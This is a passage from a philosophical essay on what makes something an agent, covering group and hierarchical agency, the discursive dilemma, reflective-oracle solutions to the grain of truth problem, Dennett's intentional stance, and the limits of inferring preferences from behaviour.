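Kulveit (2024), in *Hierarchical Agency*, wants a theory in which wholes and parts are the same type of mathematical object, so that wholes can themselves be combined. Suppose a theory models a company as a vote among its staff, and the result is a contract, which isn't an agent. The same theory can't then combine this company with others into an industry association. Kulveit also wants the theory to express conflicts between levels, such as a company that gains agency at its employees' expense or wants them to be more loyal. He thinks Cartesian frames come close, but that they represent actions better than beliefs or goals.

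Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, meet the requirement about types by treating every agent as a probability distribution over outcomes. A likelier outcome is one that the agent favours more, and the agent's utility for it is the logarithm of its probability. Members combine by logarithmic pooling:

$$P(o)=\frac{1}{Z}\prod_i P_i(o)^{\beta_i}$$

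The weights $\beta_i$ add up to 1, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The result is another distribution, so it can be a member of a larger agent.

Suppose two of a person's drives both favour an evening of reading. One gives reading 90%, music 9% and a film 1%. The other gives reading 90%, music 1% and a film 9%. Pooling them with equal weights gives reading 93.75% and the other options 3.125% each. Each drive's expected utility rises from about −0.36 to −0.32, because reading, which both favour, becomes more likely. Simple averaging would leave reading at 90% and give the other options 5% each, and each drive's expected utility would fall to about −0.45.

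Lee and colleagues prove that, with this measure of utility, averaging can never benefit one member without harming another. Averaging is equivalent to picking a dictator at random, which is also what Ngo's random ballot does if nobody bargains first. His voting proposal therefore depends on the members finding compromises before the draw. Logarithmic pooling can benefit every member, but only if there are three or more outcomes, because with two, any gain for one member is a loss for another. Even with three or more, some groups of agents are incompatible whatever the weights. When a member does gain, one of its own parts may still lose. For example, a deal that suits a sales department might be bad for one of its salespeople.

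A theory can use the same type of object at each level without settling when a group is an agent. A reader's response to *Hierarchical Agency* offers a test: a choice shows intent if some combination of beliefs and utilities would make it the single best choice. For example, two players might each be able to choose heads, choose tails or flip a coin. Each might have a good reason to flip, such as thinking the other will anticipate any deliberate choice. But if both flip, the pair has no collective intent, because the four possible results are equally likely and no utility function makes such a mixture better than every one of its components. If both choose heads, the pair could be aiming for that result.

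### Rule by one member

Wentworth's contracts turn a coalition into a single maximiser by agreement. One of Ngo's critics suggests that the members could do this more quickly by choosing a leader at random and letting the leader decide everything. Ngo replies that this would be very wasteful. He admits that one member can take control of a coalition, as a dictator can take control of a country, but he thinks dictatorships tend to lose out to other countries.

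Whether a random leader is wasteful depends on the members' utilities. In the cake example, a random leader gives Alice and Bob an expected five cakes each, the same as an even split. If utility is the square root of the number of cakes, a random leader gives each an expected utility of about 1.58, while an even split gives 2.24. But a merged maximiser that weights their utilities equally would also choose the even split. So Ngo's reply works against the random leader, but not against a merged maximiser whose weights the members have negotiated. To argue against such a maximiser, he has to rely on his earlier point that members can't foresee every choice or trust one another's reports.

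Trust is a problem for coalitions too. Ngo (2024) asks in *Coalitional agency* what would make agreements between sub-agents binding without outside enforcement. A later, better-informed version of an agent will often want to break promises that an earlier version made in ignorance. He suggests that it might keep them by reasoning that if it breaks its past self's promises, its future self will have no reason to keep the ones it makes now. Ainslie's dieter reasons similarly when she abstains tonight because her choice sets a precedent. Both lines of reasoning have the same weakness, because they work only while each self believes that its example will influence later selves.

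### Where the parts end

If every agent consists of agents, the division never stops. *Notes on Compositional Agency* describes a solution it attributes to the biologist Michael Levin. Agency comes in degrees, so each system consists of parts with slightly less of it, and there is no sharp line where agency ends. Ngo answers that the division ends with sub-agents that have very simple tasks. A sub-agent for picking up a cup might have a scope of one second, with a utility of 1 for success, 0 for failure and −10 for knocking the cup over. He thinks it hardly matters at that scale whether we call it a planner or a habit.

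This fits awkwardly with a test that *Notes on Compositional Agency* also attributes to him, under which a part counts as a sub-agent only if it responds strategically to its place in the wider world. The cup-grasping part seems to fail this test, in which case the smallest coalitions would consist of parts that aren't sub-agents, and the theory could not apply to every agent. Simple chess programs already seem to be exceptions, since they search for good moves with one fixed scoring rule and no internal factions. The thermostat has no factions either. A bacterium has receptors for several chemicals, but their signals combine to set how often it tumbles, and no receptor exaggerates its signal to outweigh the rest. The idea of sub-agents does help explain companies, where department heads exaggerate in this way.

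The company, or a person, might still be described with one complicated utility function. Lee and colleagues also prove that any agent in their framework can be split into any number of distinct sub-agents, so the existence of a split is no evidence that the agent has real parts. They don't claim that the components must correspond to identifiable mechanisms.

Ngo concedes that coalitions and AIXI-like agents would behave alike in the limit of perfect optimality. Short of that limit, he argues, an agent needs parts that don't share all their concepts. One part may produce a clever plan that a second can't criticise in detail, but the second can still warn that plans like it usually fail. That warning could be lost if both parts had to use the same set of concepts.

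That is a claim about how agents work internally, so evidence could count against it. Wentworth imagines an AI that scans all the connections in a human brain and works out the preferences embedded in them. It might find one general-purpose optimiser, or several with different aims that negotiate. He expects neither description to be complete, but he would bet that the second is much closer to the truth.

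## Groups as agents, and agency that depends on others

Groups such as courts and boards have to combine their members' yes-or-no judgements as well as their utility functions. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that a group that keeps its judgements consistent can hold views that most of its members reject. They take this as a reason to treat some groups as agents in their own right.

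### The discursive dilemma

Suppose three judges have to decide whether a defendant owes damages. By law, she owes damages if and only if there was a valid contract and she broke it.

| | Valid contract? | Did she break it? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Judge 2 | yes | no | no |
| Judge 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

In the discursive dilemma, each judge's views are consistent, but majorities hold that there was a contract, that the defendant broke it and that she is not liable.

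A different voting rule will not remove the problem. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that no rule that counts all members equally and treats all questions alike can turn every possible set of consistent individual judgements into complete and consistent group judgements. The table shows why for three judges. Take the statements "there was a contract", "she broke it" and "these are not both true". Each has exactly two supporters, so the rule must accept all three or none. If it accepts all three, the court contradicts itself. If it accepts none, the court must accept their opposites, because it has to take a side on every question. It then holds that there was no contract and also that there was one and she broke it.

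So a group that wants to be consistent can't always follow the majority. The court could vote on the first two questions and use the law to derive the answer to the third. She would then be liable, although two of the three judges think she isn't. Companies can face the same problem when they vote at different times. The bakery's three owners might agree to open a second shop if the new district likes their bread and they can afford the lease. In January a majority votes that the district likes the bread, and in March a majority votes that they can afford the lease. These votes commit the bakery to opening, even if two of the owners now think it a mistake. List and Pettit argue that such a group acts on reasons of its own.

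A reductionist will reply that there is nothing here except the members, since the judges' answers and the voting rule determine the verdict. List and Pettit accept this, but deny that the group's view on a question depends only on its members' views on that question. On a second panel, Judge 1 says yes to everything and the other two say no to everything. As before, only one judge in three thinks the defendant liable, but a court that votes on the first two questions now finds her not liable.

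The reductionist can grant this as well and say that the court's "belief" is just each judge's readiness to sign whatever the rule requires. Tomczyk (2024), in *I Act Therefore I Live?*, endorses a reply by the philosopher Dave Elder-Vass. We can explain what almost anything does by the interactions of its parts, so if such explanations took away the causal powers of wholes, hardly anything would have any. This is a fair reply, but it supports only the claim that the court has causal powers, which a clock also has. The discursive dilemma shows that a group's judgements can differ from its members', but a spreadsheet could apply the court's voting rule, so the dilemma leaves open whether the group pursues goals.

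### Groups that think and groups that last

Theories of agency differ on what else a group needs. The philosopher Donald Davidson held that an agent must have beliefs, desires and intentions, and must therefore use language and have the concepts of truth and falsity. He thought only human beings met these conditions. Tomczyk concludes that groups can count as agents only on the rival account, which is based on self-maintenance. That conclusion seems premature, because a court states its judgements in language, gives reasons for them and corrects its inconsistencies. Davidson's followers would have to explain why these judgements aren't beliefs. They could say that only the judges, and not the court, understand them.

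The self-maintenance account requires a group to produce and sustain itself, but not to understand anything. The systems theorist John Mingers doubts that groups produce and sustain themselves. A cell makes its own molecules, but a company doesn't make its employees. Employees can also leave or belong to several groups at once, so it is hard to see how they could form the company's boundary.

The sociologist Niklas Luhmann avoids the problem by treating a group as made up of communications instead of people. For example, an invoice leads to a query, which leads to a reply. Mingers objects that Luhmann doesn't explain how communications arise from what people do. Tomczyk counts groups as agents because their members' talk creates norms that then direct the members, though she accepts that this requires living members.

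Whether a group counts as an agent also depends on where we draw the boundary. Barandiaran and colleagues deny that a kitten acts when its mother moves it closer to keep it warm. Fred Cummins, whom Tomczyk follows, replies that if we treat the cat family as one system, the movement comes from inside it and the family meets all of Barandiaran and colleagues' conditions for agency. If this were right, groups would very easily qualify as agents. But the mother's survival doesn't depend on the kitten as the kitten's depends on her, so the family may fail the test of closure.

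Stapleton and Froese (2015), in *Is Collective Agency a Coherent Idea?*, apply the same conditions to animal groups. Programmers can simulate a flock of birds with three rules: avoid collisions, match your neighbours' velocity and stay near the centre. Such a flock may be an individual, and it moves itself. But Stapleton and Froese do not see how it could have norms of its own. The flock exists as long as the birds follow the rules and stops existing when they don't, so it has no intermediate state to correct.

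Stapleton and Froese consider colonies like those of ants perhaps the clearest example of an agent made of agents. An ant colony can be short of food, too hot or under attack and still exist, and the ants' responses bring it back within safe limits. The ants also keep out strangers, which they recognise by chemical markers, and raise the colony's new members. An animal's body, by contrast, may control its cells so tightly, even causing some to destroy themselves, that the cells are no longer clearly agents.

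A company is more like the colony than the flock. It can lose money or staff and recover by cutting costs or hiring. A dormant company, which exists only as an entry in a register, doesn't recover in this way, so on this account the agent is the working organisation, not the legal person. Stapleton and Froese say only that institutions may fit the criteria. They also warn that strengthening the agency of an institution as a whole would reduce its members' liberty.

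### Agency as a social status

In all these cases, the other agents are parts of the agent. Timaite and Castelle, in *Agents without Agency*, make a more radical claim, that agency is never a property of an individual. They take over an analysis by the anthropologists N. J. Enfield and Paul Kockelman, which has two dimensions:

- Flexibility is the capacity to control one's behaviour, to design it to accomplish something and to foresee how others will react.
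- Accountability means that others may praise or blame the behaviour, and that the agent may have a right or a duty to behave in that way and to give reasons for it.

An isolated system might have some flexibility, but it can't be accountable, because accountability consists partly in how others respond. Timaite and Castelle hold that agency is meaningless without accountability. They conclude that people settle through their dealings with one another who is an agent, and that it makes no sense to call a system more or less agentic. This last claim contradicts Chai and Railton's graded agential profiles.

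Timaite and Castelle draw some of their evidence from studies of how people attribute agency. In one experiment, some chatbot users regarded the chatbot as an agent and others did not. The law can also change who is answerable. California has granted self-driving cars a limited licence to operate and has revoked one, which Timaite and Castelle describe as granting and revoking agency. They compare six definitions of an agent from 1990s AI research and find an element of accountability only in Cristiano Castelfranchi's. They worry that firms will call their products agents to shift the blame when the products fail.

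The evidence supports a weaker conclusion than theirs, namely that people disagree about what is an agent and that institutions decide whom to hold responsible. Similarly, a jury decides whether a defendant goes to prison, but its verdict doesn't determine whether he committed the crime. To conclude from the way people attribute agency that agency consists in being attributed, one must also assume that accountability is part of agency.

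The solitary bacterium is a reason to doubt that premise. Stapleton and Froese hold that it meets all three of the conditions set by Barandiaran and colleagues. It swims towards sugar without being accountable to anyone, and bacteria did this long before there was anyone to hold them to account. The way bacteria swim did not change when biologists began to treat them as agents, which counts against replying that they became agents at that point. Timaite and Castelle would do better to deny that the bacterium is an agent in their sense. Their account would then be a plausible theory of responsible agents, and other kinds of agent would need other theories.

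The psychologist Michael Tomasello gives other agents a more limited role. He models agency as feedback control, in which an organism compares what it perceives with a goal and decides what to do about the difference. He thinks that it evolved in four stages:

| Kind of agency | First found in | What is new |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directed | ancient vertebrates | pursuing a goal flexibly |
| Intentional | ancient mammals | imagining possible actions before choosing one |
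| Rational | ancient great apes | monitoring how one is deciding, and understanding causes and intentions |
| Socially normative | ancient humans | regulating oneself by standards shared with others |

Before choosing between two paths, a rat looks back and forth, apparently comparing them in its imagination. A chimpanzee that sees one end of a balance beam tip down infers that the cup on that end holds the banana.

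In the first step of the human stage, early humans foraged in pairs and formed goals that both partners knew they shared. Partners protested when they were let down, and in time each came to hold herself to the partnership's standards. In the second step, by about 150,000 years ago, whole cultural groups were regulating their members in this way. Children learned the group's norms as objective facts about how to do things, not as their parents' preferences.

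Only this last stage requires other agents. Tomasello doesn't count bacteria as agents, since he thinks the first single-celled organisms just moved around with open mouths. The bacterium is therefore no objection to his theory. But a lizard hunting alone is an agent by his standards, and it is an equally good counterexample to the claim that all agency is social. Even socially normative agents don't always need other people present. A castaway can keep a promise alone because she learned to hold herself to promises when she lived among other people.

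### Two ideal agents in one world

AIXI has trouble in a world that contains a second AIXI, because that world is not among its computable hypotheses and so has a probability of zero. A Bayesian learner updates on new data by multiplying the probability of each hypothesis by a factor that depends on how well the hypothesis predicted the data. Repeated updates can raise a probability of one in a million until that hypothesis dominates, but they cannot raise a probability of zero.

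The economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed in 1993 that players who repeat a game indefinitely will come close to a Nash equilibrium if they meet two conditions. Each must give some positive probability to the strategies the others are really using (a "grain of truth"), and each must do what is best given its beliefs. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own. The grain-of-truth problem is to find a large set of strategies that lets players meet both conditions.

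*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) begins with a small set of strategies for two players repeating the prisoner's dilemma. In each round, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both would do better if both cooperated than if both defected. Each strategy in the set cooperates until a particular round, or until the opponent defects, and defects from then on. If each player believes that the other is using one of these strategies, its best response is to cooperate until the other's defection seems close enough, and then defect forever. This response is also in the set, so each player's hypotheses include the strategy the other is using. If we add tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, the best response is no longer in the set.

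*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* explains why adding the missing strategy doesn't help. If we expand the second player's hypotheses to include the first player's best response, the second player's beliefs change, and its own best response may change too. The first player's hypotheses may not include that new response. We need a set of strategies that already contains the best responses to beliefs about that set.

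Leike and colleagues construct one with reflective oracles. An oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions a program could not answer by itself. The construction works as follows:

1. Every player is a program that can toss coins and consult the same oracle. Each question has the form "Does program $T$, given input $x$, output 1 with probability greater than $p$?"
2. $T$ may consult the oracle too, so the oracle has to answer questions about programs whose behaviour depends on its answers.
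3. This threatens a paradox. Suppose $T$ asks whether it will itself output 1 with probability greater than 1/2, and then does the opposite. If the answer is yes, $T$ outputs 0, and if it is no, $T$ outputs 1. Either answer is wrong.
4. The definition allows for such cases. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is above $p$ and no if it is below, but it may answer at random if the probability is exactly $p$. Suppose it says yes to $T$ with probability $r$. Then $T$ outputs 1 with probability $1-r$. If $r$ is less than 1/2, $1-r$ is greater than 1/2, so the oracle should always say yes. If $r$ is greater than 1/2, it should always say no. Only $r = 1/2$ is consistent.
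5. Fallenstein and two colleagues had already proved that a single oracle can be consistent in this way for all programs at once.
6. A player can now choose between actions $a$ and $b$ with one question. Let $V(a)$ and $V(b)$ be their expected values, on a scale from 0 to 1. The player asks whether a program that outputs 1 with probability $\tfrac{1}{2}(1+V(a)-V(b))$ does so with probability greater than 1/2. The answer is yes if $a$ is better and no if $b$ is better. The best response is therefore also a program that consults the oracle, so it is in the set.

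The resulting set contains every computable strategy and the best responses. Players using these strategies can handle a game in which one wins if their two coins match and the other wins if they differ. Neither can have a predictable strategy, because the other would exploit it. With a reflective oracle, they can find heads and tails equally good, and the oracle's random answers make each play heads half the time. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, find it surprising that random play arises here, since Bayesian theory doesn't require a player to randomise.

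A grain of truth is not enough for players to approach a Nash equilibrium if they don't know what game they are in. A player that believes an action might do permanent damage will avoid it, and may never find out that it was safe. Leike and colleagues use Thompson sampling, in which a player picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by its current probability, and acts for a while as if it were true. Players who do this explore enough to approach a Nash equilibrium. According to Wyeth and colleagues, Leike and colleagues concentrated on unknown games in their 2016 paper and did not fully prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, in which the game is known. Wyeth and colleagues supply a proof for known games.

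No computer can run a reflective oracle exactly. A program can produce guesses that eventually settle on the right answers, but it can't detect when they have settled. The players also have to share one oracle, which in effect selects a consistent set of beliefs for all of them. If a game has several equilibria, sharing the oracle already partly coordinates the players. The result shows that ideal agents can predict one another without contradiction, but it provides much less information about how two agents without a shared oracle would do so.

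*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* extends these results to agents that predict their own actions along with everything else. Each of such an agent's hypotheses describes a whole universe that includes the agent. The agent has to give every action a positive probability, which avoids the 0/0 that Emmy ran into when she was certain she would take the ten dollars. It can also treat its own choice as evidence about agents like itself.

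Suppose the agent plays the prisoner's dilemma once against a copy of itself. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. If the agent thinks that its copy will make the same choice with probability $q$, it expects $3q$ from cooperating and $q+5(1-q)$ from defecting, so it cooperates if $q$ is greater than 5/7. An agent that regarded the copy's choice as independent of its own would defect.

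The main theorem is that embedded agents with a grain of truth converge to a "subjective embedded equilibrium", in which each agent's policy is close to optimal according to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its choices correlate with those of others. Another theorem is that under Solomonoff's prior, an agent's own policy always carries some information about its environment, because a universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents. The paper also proves that there is a universal predictor that can reason consistently about universes whose inhabitants use that same predictor. This is an alternative to reflective oracles.

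None of this proves that cooperating with a copy is rational. The framework treats choices as evidence from the start, and one stated reason for this is that it makes new forms of cooperation possible. The agents may also be wrong about how similar they are, and they reach an equilibrium based on their true similarities only under further conditions.

AIXI's difficulty shows that a theory of ideal agents should allow them to meet one another, but not that an agent needs other agents. AIXI has its grain of truth when it is alone in a computable world, and thermostats and bacteria have no hypotheses about rivals to get wrong. Courts and ant colonies are evidence about agency in general only if we accept that they are agents. If we do, they show that an agent need not have a single body, but not that every agent is a group. Timaite and Castelle's claim is the only one in this section about what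 all agency consists in, and a lone bacterium or lizard is evidence against it.

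## Agency as something an observer ascribes

Timaite and Castelle think that people settle among themselves who is an agent. Dennett's theory also involves an observer who ascribes agency, but he thinks an ascription can fail, because predictions based on it may turn out wrong. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, describes three strategies, or stances, for predicting what a thing will do:

- From the physical stance, we rely on what the thing is made of and on the laws of physics. A cook does this when she predicts what will happen to a pot left too long on the burner.
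- From the design stance, we ignore the material and assume that the thing will do what its design requires. We can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether a spring or a battery drives it. If someone fills the clock with liquid helium, we have to go back to physics.
- From the intentional stance, we treat the thing as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe, given its situation and purpose, and what it ought to want. We then predict that it will pursue what it wants in the light of what it believes.

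The intentional stance often gives imprecise predictions. In chess it seldom picks out a single move, but it may narrow the legal moves to about half a dozen plausible ones. Dennett thinks it works at least a little for people, fish, clams and even lightning. An electrician once told him that lightning always "wants" to find the best way to ground.

He claims that anything whose behaviour we can predict reliably and extensively in this way is a believer in the fullest sense. On this view, once we know how well the stance works for a system, there is no further question about whether the system really has beliefs and desires. The same holds for agency, because taking the stance means treating the system as a rational agent.

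### The lectern and the Martians

Dennett considers the objection that his account makes everything an agent, even a lectern. We could correctly predict that a lectern will stay where it is by supposing that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. Dennett replies that treating the lectern as an agent gives us no new predictive power, because we already knew it would stay put and made up the beliefs and desires to match.

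By this standard, the thermostat is an agent for a householder who finds it mysterious but not for an engineer who understands its wiring. Agency would then depend on how clever the observer is. The philosopher Robert Nozick made this point by imagining Martians who can predict human behaviour particle by particle. They would not need the intentional stance to predict us, just as the engineer does not need it to predict the thermostat.

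Dennett answers that the Martians would miss something. They could predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers and vocal cords as she orders 500 shares in General Motors, but countless other movements would have placed the same order and affected the market in the same way. The Martians would not see what these movements have in common unless they described them as ways of ordering shares. We are free to take the stance or not, but how well it works is an objective fact.

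The bakery passes this test easily. It can reorder flour by phone, by email or in person, and we can predict that it will do so without knowing which member of staff will act. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* makes a similar point about animals. An animal looks for food in many ways in response to many cues, and no single chemical explanation covers just those cases. The animal's desire for food unifies them. This argument does not apply to the thermostat, because one mechanism explains every time it closes the switch. It applies little better to the bacterium's swimming, since the bacterium's receptors all work by changing how often it tumbles.

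Dennett sees no sharp line between the thermostat and us. He points out that the thermostat's "belief" that the room is cold has very little content, because the same device could regulate the water level in a tank if we connected it to different equipment. As we give it eyes, ears, some knowledge of geography and the ability to shop for fuel, it becomes harder to move it to another job without changing how it works inside. Although his test is only about behaviour, Dennett thinks a system needs a complex internal organisation to do well on it.

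### Are the patterns real?

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) compares beliefs to centres of gravity, which are abstract but help us describe real forces. He explains what he means by "real" with an image of 900 dots, in ten rows of ninety. Each row alternates ten black dots with ten white dots, so the image shows five black bars. Sending it dot by dot takes 900 bits, but sending the rule takes far fewer.

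The rule is still useful if some of the dots are wrong. Any dot's position can be given in 10 bits, so correcting nine errors takes 90 bits. If a quarter of the dots are wrong, an efficient code needs about 730 bits plus the rule. If half of them are wrong at random, the rule saves nothing. By Dennett's criterion, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot list, whether or not anyone can find it.

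He applies this to the Game of Life, where one can in principle build a computer out of gliders and other shapes. Suppose such a computer plays chess against itself. We could predict its next move by calculating the states of a few trillion cells through a few hundred thousand steps, or by working out what the best move is. The second method sometimes fails, because the program may play badly or a stray glider may break the machine, but it saves an enormous amount of work, even though we know the physics of that world completely.

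Dennett calls his position mild realism. Jerry Fodor's stronger realism requires beliefs to correspond to structures in the brain. Richard Rorty thinks the pattern exists only in the observer's mind. Dennett objects that we successfully bet on one another's beliefs and desires every day, whereas nobody has ever got rich by betting on the patterns of astrology.

Dennett's realism still leaves the observer some choice. Suppose Brown and Jones both predict what Ella will do, using different accounts of her beliefs and desires. Each is right 90% of the time, but they are wrong on different occasions, and neither could improve his account by studying those occasions. Dennett thinks that both accounts then describe real patterns, and that no deeper fact makes one of them the true description of her mind. Davidson had compared such rival accounts to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales. Dennett thinks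 this comparison understates the difference, because switching scales never changes a weather forecast, whereas Brown might predict Ella's suicide when Jones does not.

McAllister (2026) goes further in *Is any pattern nonreal?*, arguing that if any of the infinitely many ways to divide data into pattern and noise yields a real pattern, they all do. One possible reply, that some descriptions are much shorter than others, does not help us test for agency, because a lectern's movements are easier to compress than a person's. To exclude the lectern, Dennett needs his earlier requirement that talk of beliefs and desires should improve on the other descriptions we have.

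### Goals and beliefs for any behaviour

In *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2025), McGregor, timorl and Virgo ask which goals and beliefs an observer could ascribe to a system if she knew everything about its behaviour but nothing about its internal workings. The proofs are in a companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025).

The observer starts with the system's policy, which may be random. She then imagines a world for it, called a teleo-environment. This world receives the system's actions and returns sensor readings. At each step it may also register a success, which the system cannot detect. Let $S(\pi,\varepsilon)$ be the probability that policy $\pi$ succeeds at least once in teleo-environment $\varepsilon$. The policy is optimal for $\varepsilon$ if

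$$S(\pi,\varepsilon)\ge S(\pi',\varepsilon)\quad\text{for every policy }\pi'.$$

If so, the observer can consistently describe the system as believing that it is in $\varepsilon$ and wanting to succeed there. For the thermostat, she might imagine a house where an inspector checks the temperature once, without warning, and the thermostat succeeds if he finds it close to 20 degrees. The imagined world need not resemble the real one, because it represents what the system supposedly believes.

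Every system has at least one such reading, because if success is impossible in the imagined world, all policies do equally well there and even a wall's policy is optimal. That reading is trivial, so McGregor and colleagues also ask when a reading specifies a system's behaviour, meaning that the system's policy is the only optimal one under that reading. They prove that a policy can be specified in this way if and only if it is deterministic.

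A random policy is a mixture of deterministic ones, and its chance of success is the average of theirs. If the mixture is optimal, its components must be too, so it cannot be the only optimal policy. But for any deterministic policy, the observer can imagine a world in which any departure from it makes success impossible. A reading can therefore single out a thermostat's behaviour as the only optimal policy, but not that of a bacterium, which tumbles at random. This counts against using such readings to separate agents from mere mechanisms.

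Limits on memory change the result. Suppose a driver has to take the second of two identical exits but can't remember whether she has already passed one. If she always exits, she leaves too early, and if she never exits, she misses both. If she exits with probability $p$ at each exit, she succeeds with probability $(1-p)p$, which reaches its maximum of 1/4 at $p=1/2$. So among policies without memory, a random one can be uniquely optimal.

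### A belief that depends on not having succeeded

McGregor and colleagues also prove a theorem about how the ascribed beliefs change over time. We can turn their abstract example into a story. A stranded sailor has fired one flare to the north and has one left. A ship is to the north with probability 0.9, and otherwise to the south. Its crew will see any flare fired towards them, but the sailor can't tell whether they have seen one. Her only goal is for them to see at least one flare.

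- If she fires north again, someone sees her only if the ship is to the north, so her overall chance is 0.9.
- If she fires south, a northern ship has already seen her and a southern one will see her now, so her overall chance is 0.9 + 0.1 = 1.

She should therefore fire south, although the ship is probably to the north. Suppose the observer updates the sailor's ascribed beliefs using only what the sailor has done and sensed. The probability of a northern ship is still 0.9, and an agent with that belief who wanted a success from now on would fire north. To get the right answer, the observer also has to condition on the first flare not having succeeded:

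$$P(\text{north}\mid\text{not yet seen})=\frac{0.9\times 0}{0.9\times 0+0.1\times 1}=0.$$

Sometimes it is still better to act on the likelier case. If a northern ship would miss each flare with probability 1/2, the same calculation gives 0.45/0.55, or about 0.82. Firing north again then gives an overall chance of 0.675, compared with 0.55 for firing south.

McGregor and colleagues call this rule value-laden filtering. They prove that if a policy is optimal for a teleo-environment, then after any possible sequence of actions and readings, the rest of the policy is optimal for the teleo-environment as updated by the rule. This result does not always hold for systems with limited memory, such as the driver.

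In the first version of the story, the rule makes the sailor "believe" that nobody has seen her, when somebody probably has. On another reading, she believes that a ship to the north has probably seen her already, and she places no value on being seen again. Her beliefs then update in the ordinary way. McGregor and colleagues prove that an optimal policy always has a reading of this second kind. The two readings attribute different beliefs to her, and we could not tell which is right by watching her, however long we watched.

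They acknowledge that they have no way to rank such readings. We could read the thermostat as wanting a warm room, or as believing that doing anything other than what it does would be disastrous, and both readings count equally. The mathematics does not yet capture Dennett's idea that some readings are more useful than others.

### Why simplicity doesn't reveal the goal

AI researchers face the same difficulty in inverse reinforcement learning, the attempt to infer a person's goals from her behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell noted in 2000 that a reward of zero for everything is consistent with any behaviour, because it makes every policy optimal. A natural response is to look for the simplest explanation that also allows for human error.

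Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that observing an irrational agent's behaviour and favouring simple explanations is not enough to infer its preferences. They explain a policy $\pi$ by a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which contains all of the agent's rationality and biases and turns rewards into behaviour, so that $p(R)=\pi$. Any reward function fits any policy if we choose a suitable planner, such as one that ignores the rewards and always produces that policy.

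Take Ainslie's dieter, who plans to abstain but eats ice cream at midnight. Each of these explanations fits everything she does:

| Her planner | Her rewards |
|---|---|
| picks the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she actually does, 0 for anything else |
| picks the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she actually does, 0 for anything else |
| produces her actual behaviour whatever the rewards | 0 for everything |
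| plans for her health but often gives in to temptation | high for good health, lower for ice cream |

Only the last explanation is sensible, but the first three are among the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair, meaning a planner and its rewards, by the length of the shortest program that describes it. A program can compute the policy from any pair that fits, and a few more lines turn the policy into any of the first three pairs. So the shortest program for each of those three is at most slightly longer than the shortest program for any pair that fits.

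The behaviour also fits an explanation that reverses both the planner and the rewards of the sensible one. Let $-p$ be the planner that treats every reward as its opposite, so that $-p(R)=p(-R)$. Then $-p(-R)=p(R)$. The two minus signs add very little to the program, so simplicity gives us almost no reason to think the dieter wants to be healthy rather than ill.

These results assume a programming language in which such operations are short, but one could invent a language that expresses the sensible explanation in a single symbol. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but have not proved, that the sensible explanation is more complex than the first three. They argue that it has to specify the exact size of many biases, and that people's judgements of what is rational vary between cultures and even within one person.

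Yet people often agree about what others want. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation. Dennett makes such an assumption when he tells us to ascribe to a system the beliefs and desires it ought to have, beginning with desires for survival, comfort and food. This rules out the interpretation that the dieter wants to be ill but always chooses the worst way to achieve it. Davidson's principle of charity is a related idea.

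A realist can accept this and say we should look beyond behaviour. The theorems concern an observer who knows the dieter's whole policy but nothing about her brain. Evidence about the brain could help, for example by showing that she has a mechanism for planning meals. But some ambiguity may remain, because we would still have to decide whether a signal in that mechanism represents a reward or a penalty. The organisational account offers another answer for the bacterium, because sugar keeps its metabolism going however we interpret its swimming.

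### Is agency relative to a frame?

Abel and colleagues argue that we can only measure a system's agency relative to a reference frame, a set of prior choices about what to count. They split Barandiaran and colleagues' three conditions into four: individuality, being the source of one's actions, having goals, and adapting in pursuit of them. They argue that we must make an arbitrary choice before we can decide whether a system meets any of these conditions.

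The second claim doesn't follow from the first. Whether a mushroom is poisonous depends on who eats it, but if a human will eat it, we can't choose to assess it as food for slugs. So we have to ask, for each property, whether the choice is arbitrary.

An individual needs a boundary, and Jiang showed that moving an agent's boundary can change its optimal policy. But moving the boundary may just change which system we are asking about. A thermostat alone and a thermostat with its boiler do different things, so it isn't arbitrary to give different answers about them. Abel and colleagues anticipate this reply and say that their argument doesn't rest on the boundary alone.

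On the source of action, Abel and colleagues cite a method by Kenton and colleagues for finding agents in causal models. The method's results depend on the variables in the model, so Abel and colleagues infer that one plausible choice of variables can reveal an agent when another does not. This would show that the choice is arbitrary if the two models were equally good. But if one of them leaves out the thermostat's sensor, an experimenter can heat the sensor and discover that the model is incomplete.

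The argument is strongest for goals. A rock could have the goal of rolling downhill, and a broken thermostat that always gives the same output could have the goal of giving it. Abel and colleagues say we need an extra principle to exclude such goals as meaningless, and Armstrong and Mindermann's results suggest that we can't get one from behaviour alone. But the choice of principle is arbitrary only if nothing besides behaviour is relevant. Barandiaran and colleagues think something else is relevant, since they derive a cell's norms from what it needs to keep itself going.

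To examine adaptation, Abel and colleagues consider a policy that assigns a fixed action to each input. The policy is adaptive if any change in output counts, but not if we regard it as one unchanging rule. This looks like an ambiguity in the word "adaptive", which can mean either responding or learning. A thermostat responds to the temperature but never learns, and neither fact depends on a frame.

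Abel and colleagues claim that *any* measurement of agency depends on a frame, but their four premises, even if correct, would not quite establish this. The premises cover only "nearly all" agents, "many" systems, or the existence of certain cases, so some systems might still get the same verdict in every reasonable frame. Abel and colleagues describe their argument as purely philosophical and leave a formal definition of a frame and a proof to future work.

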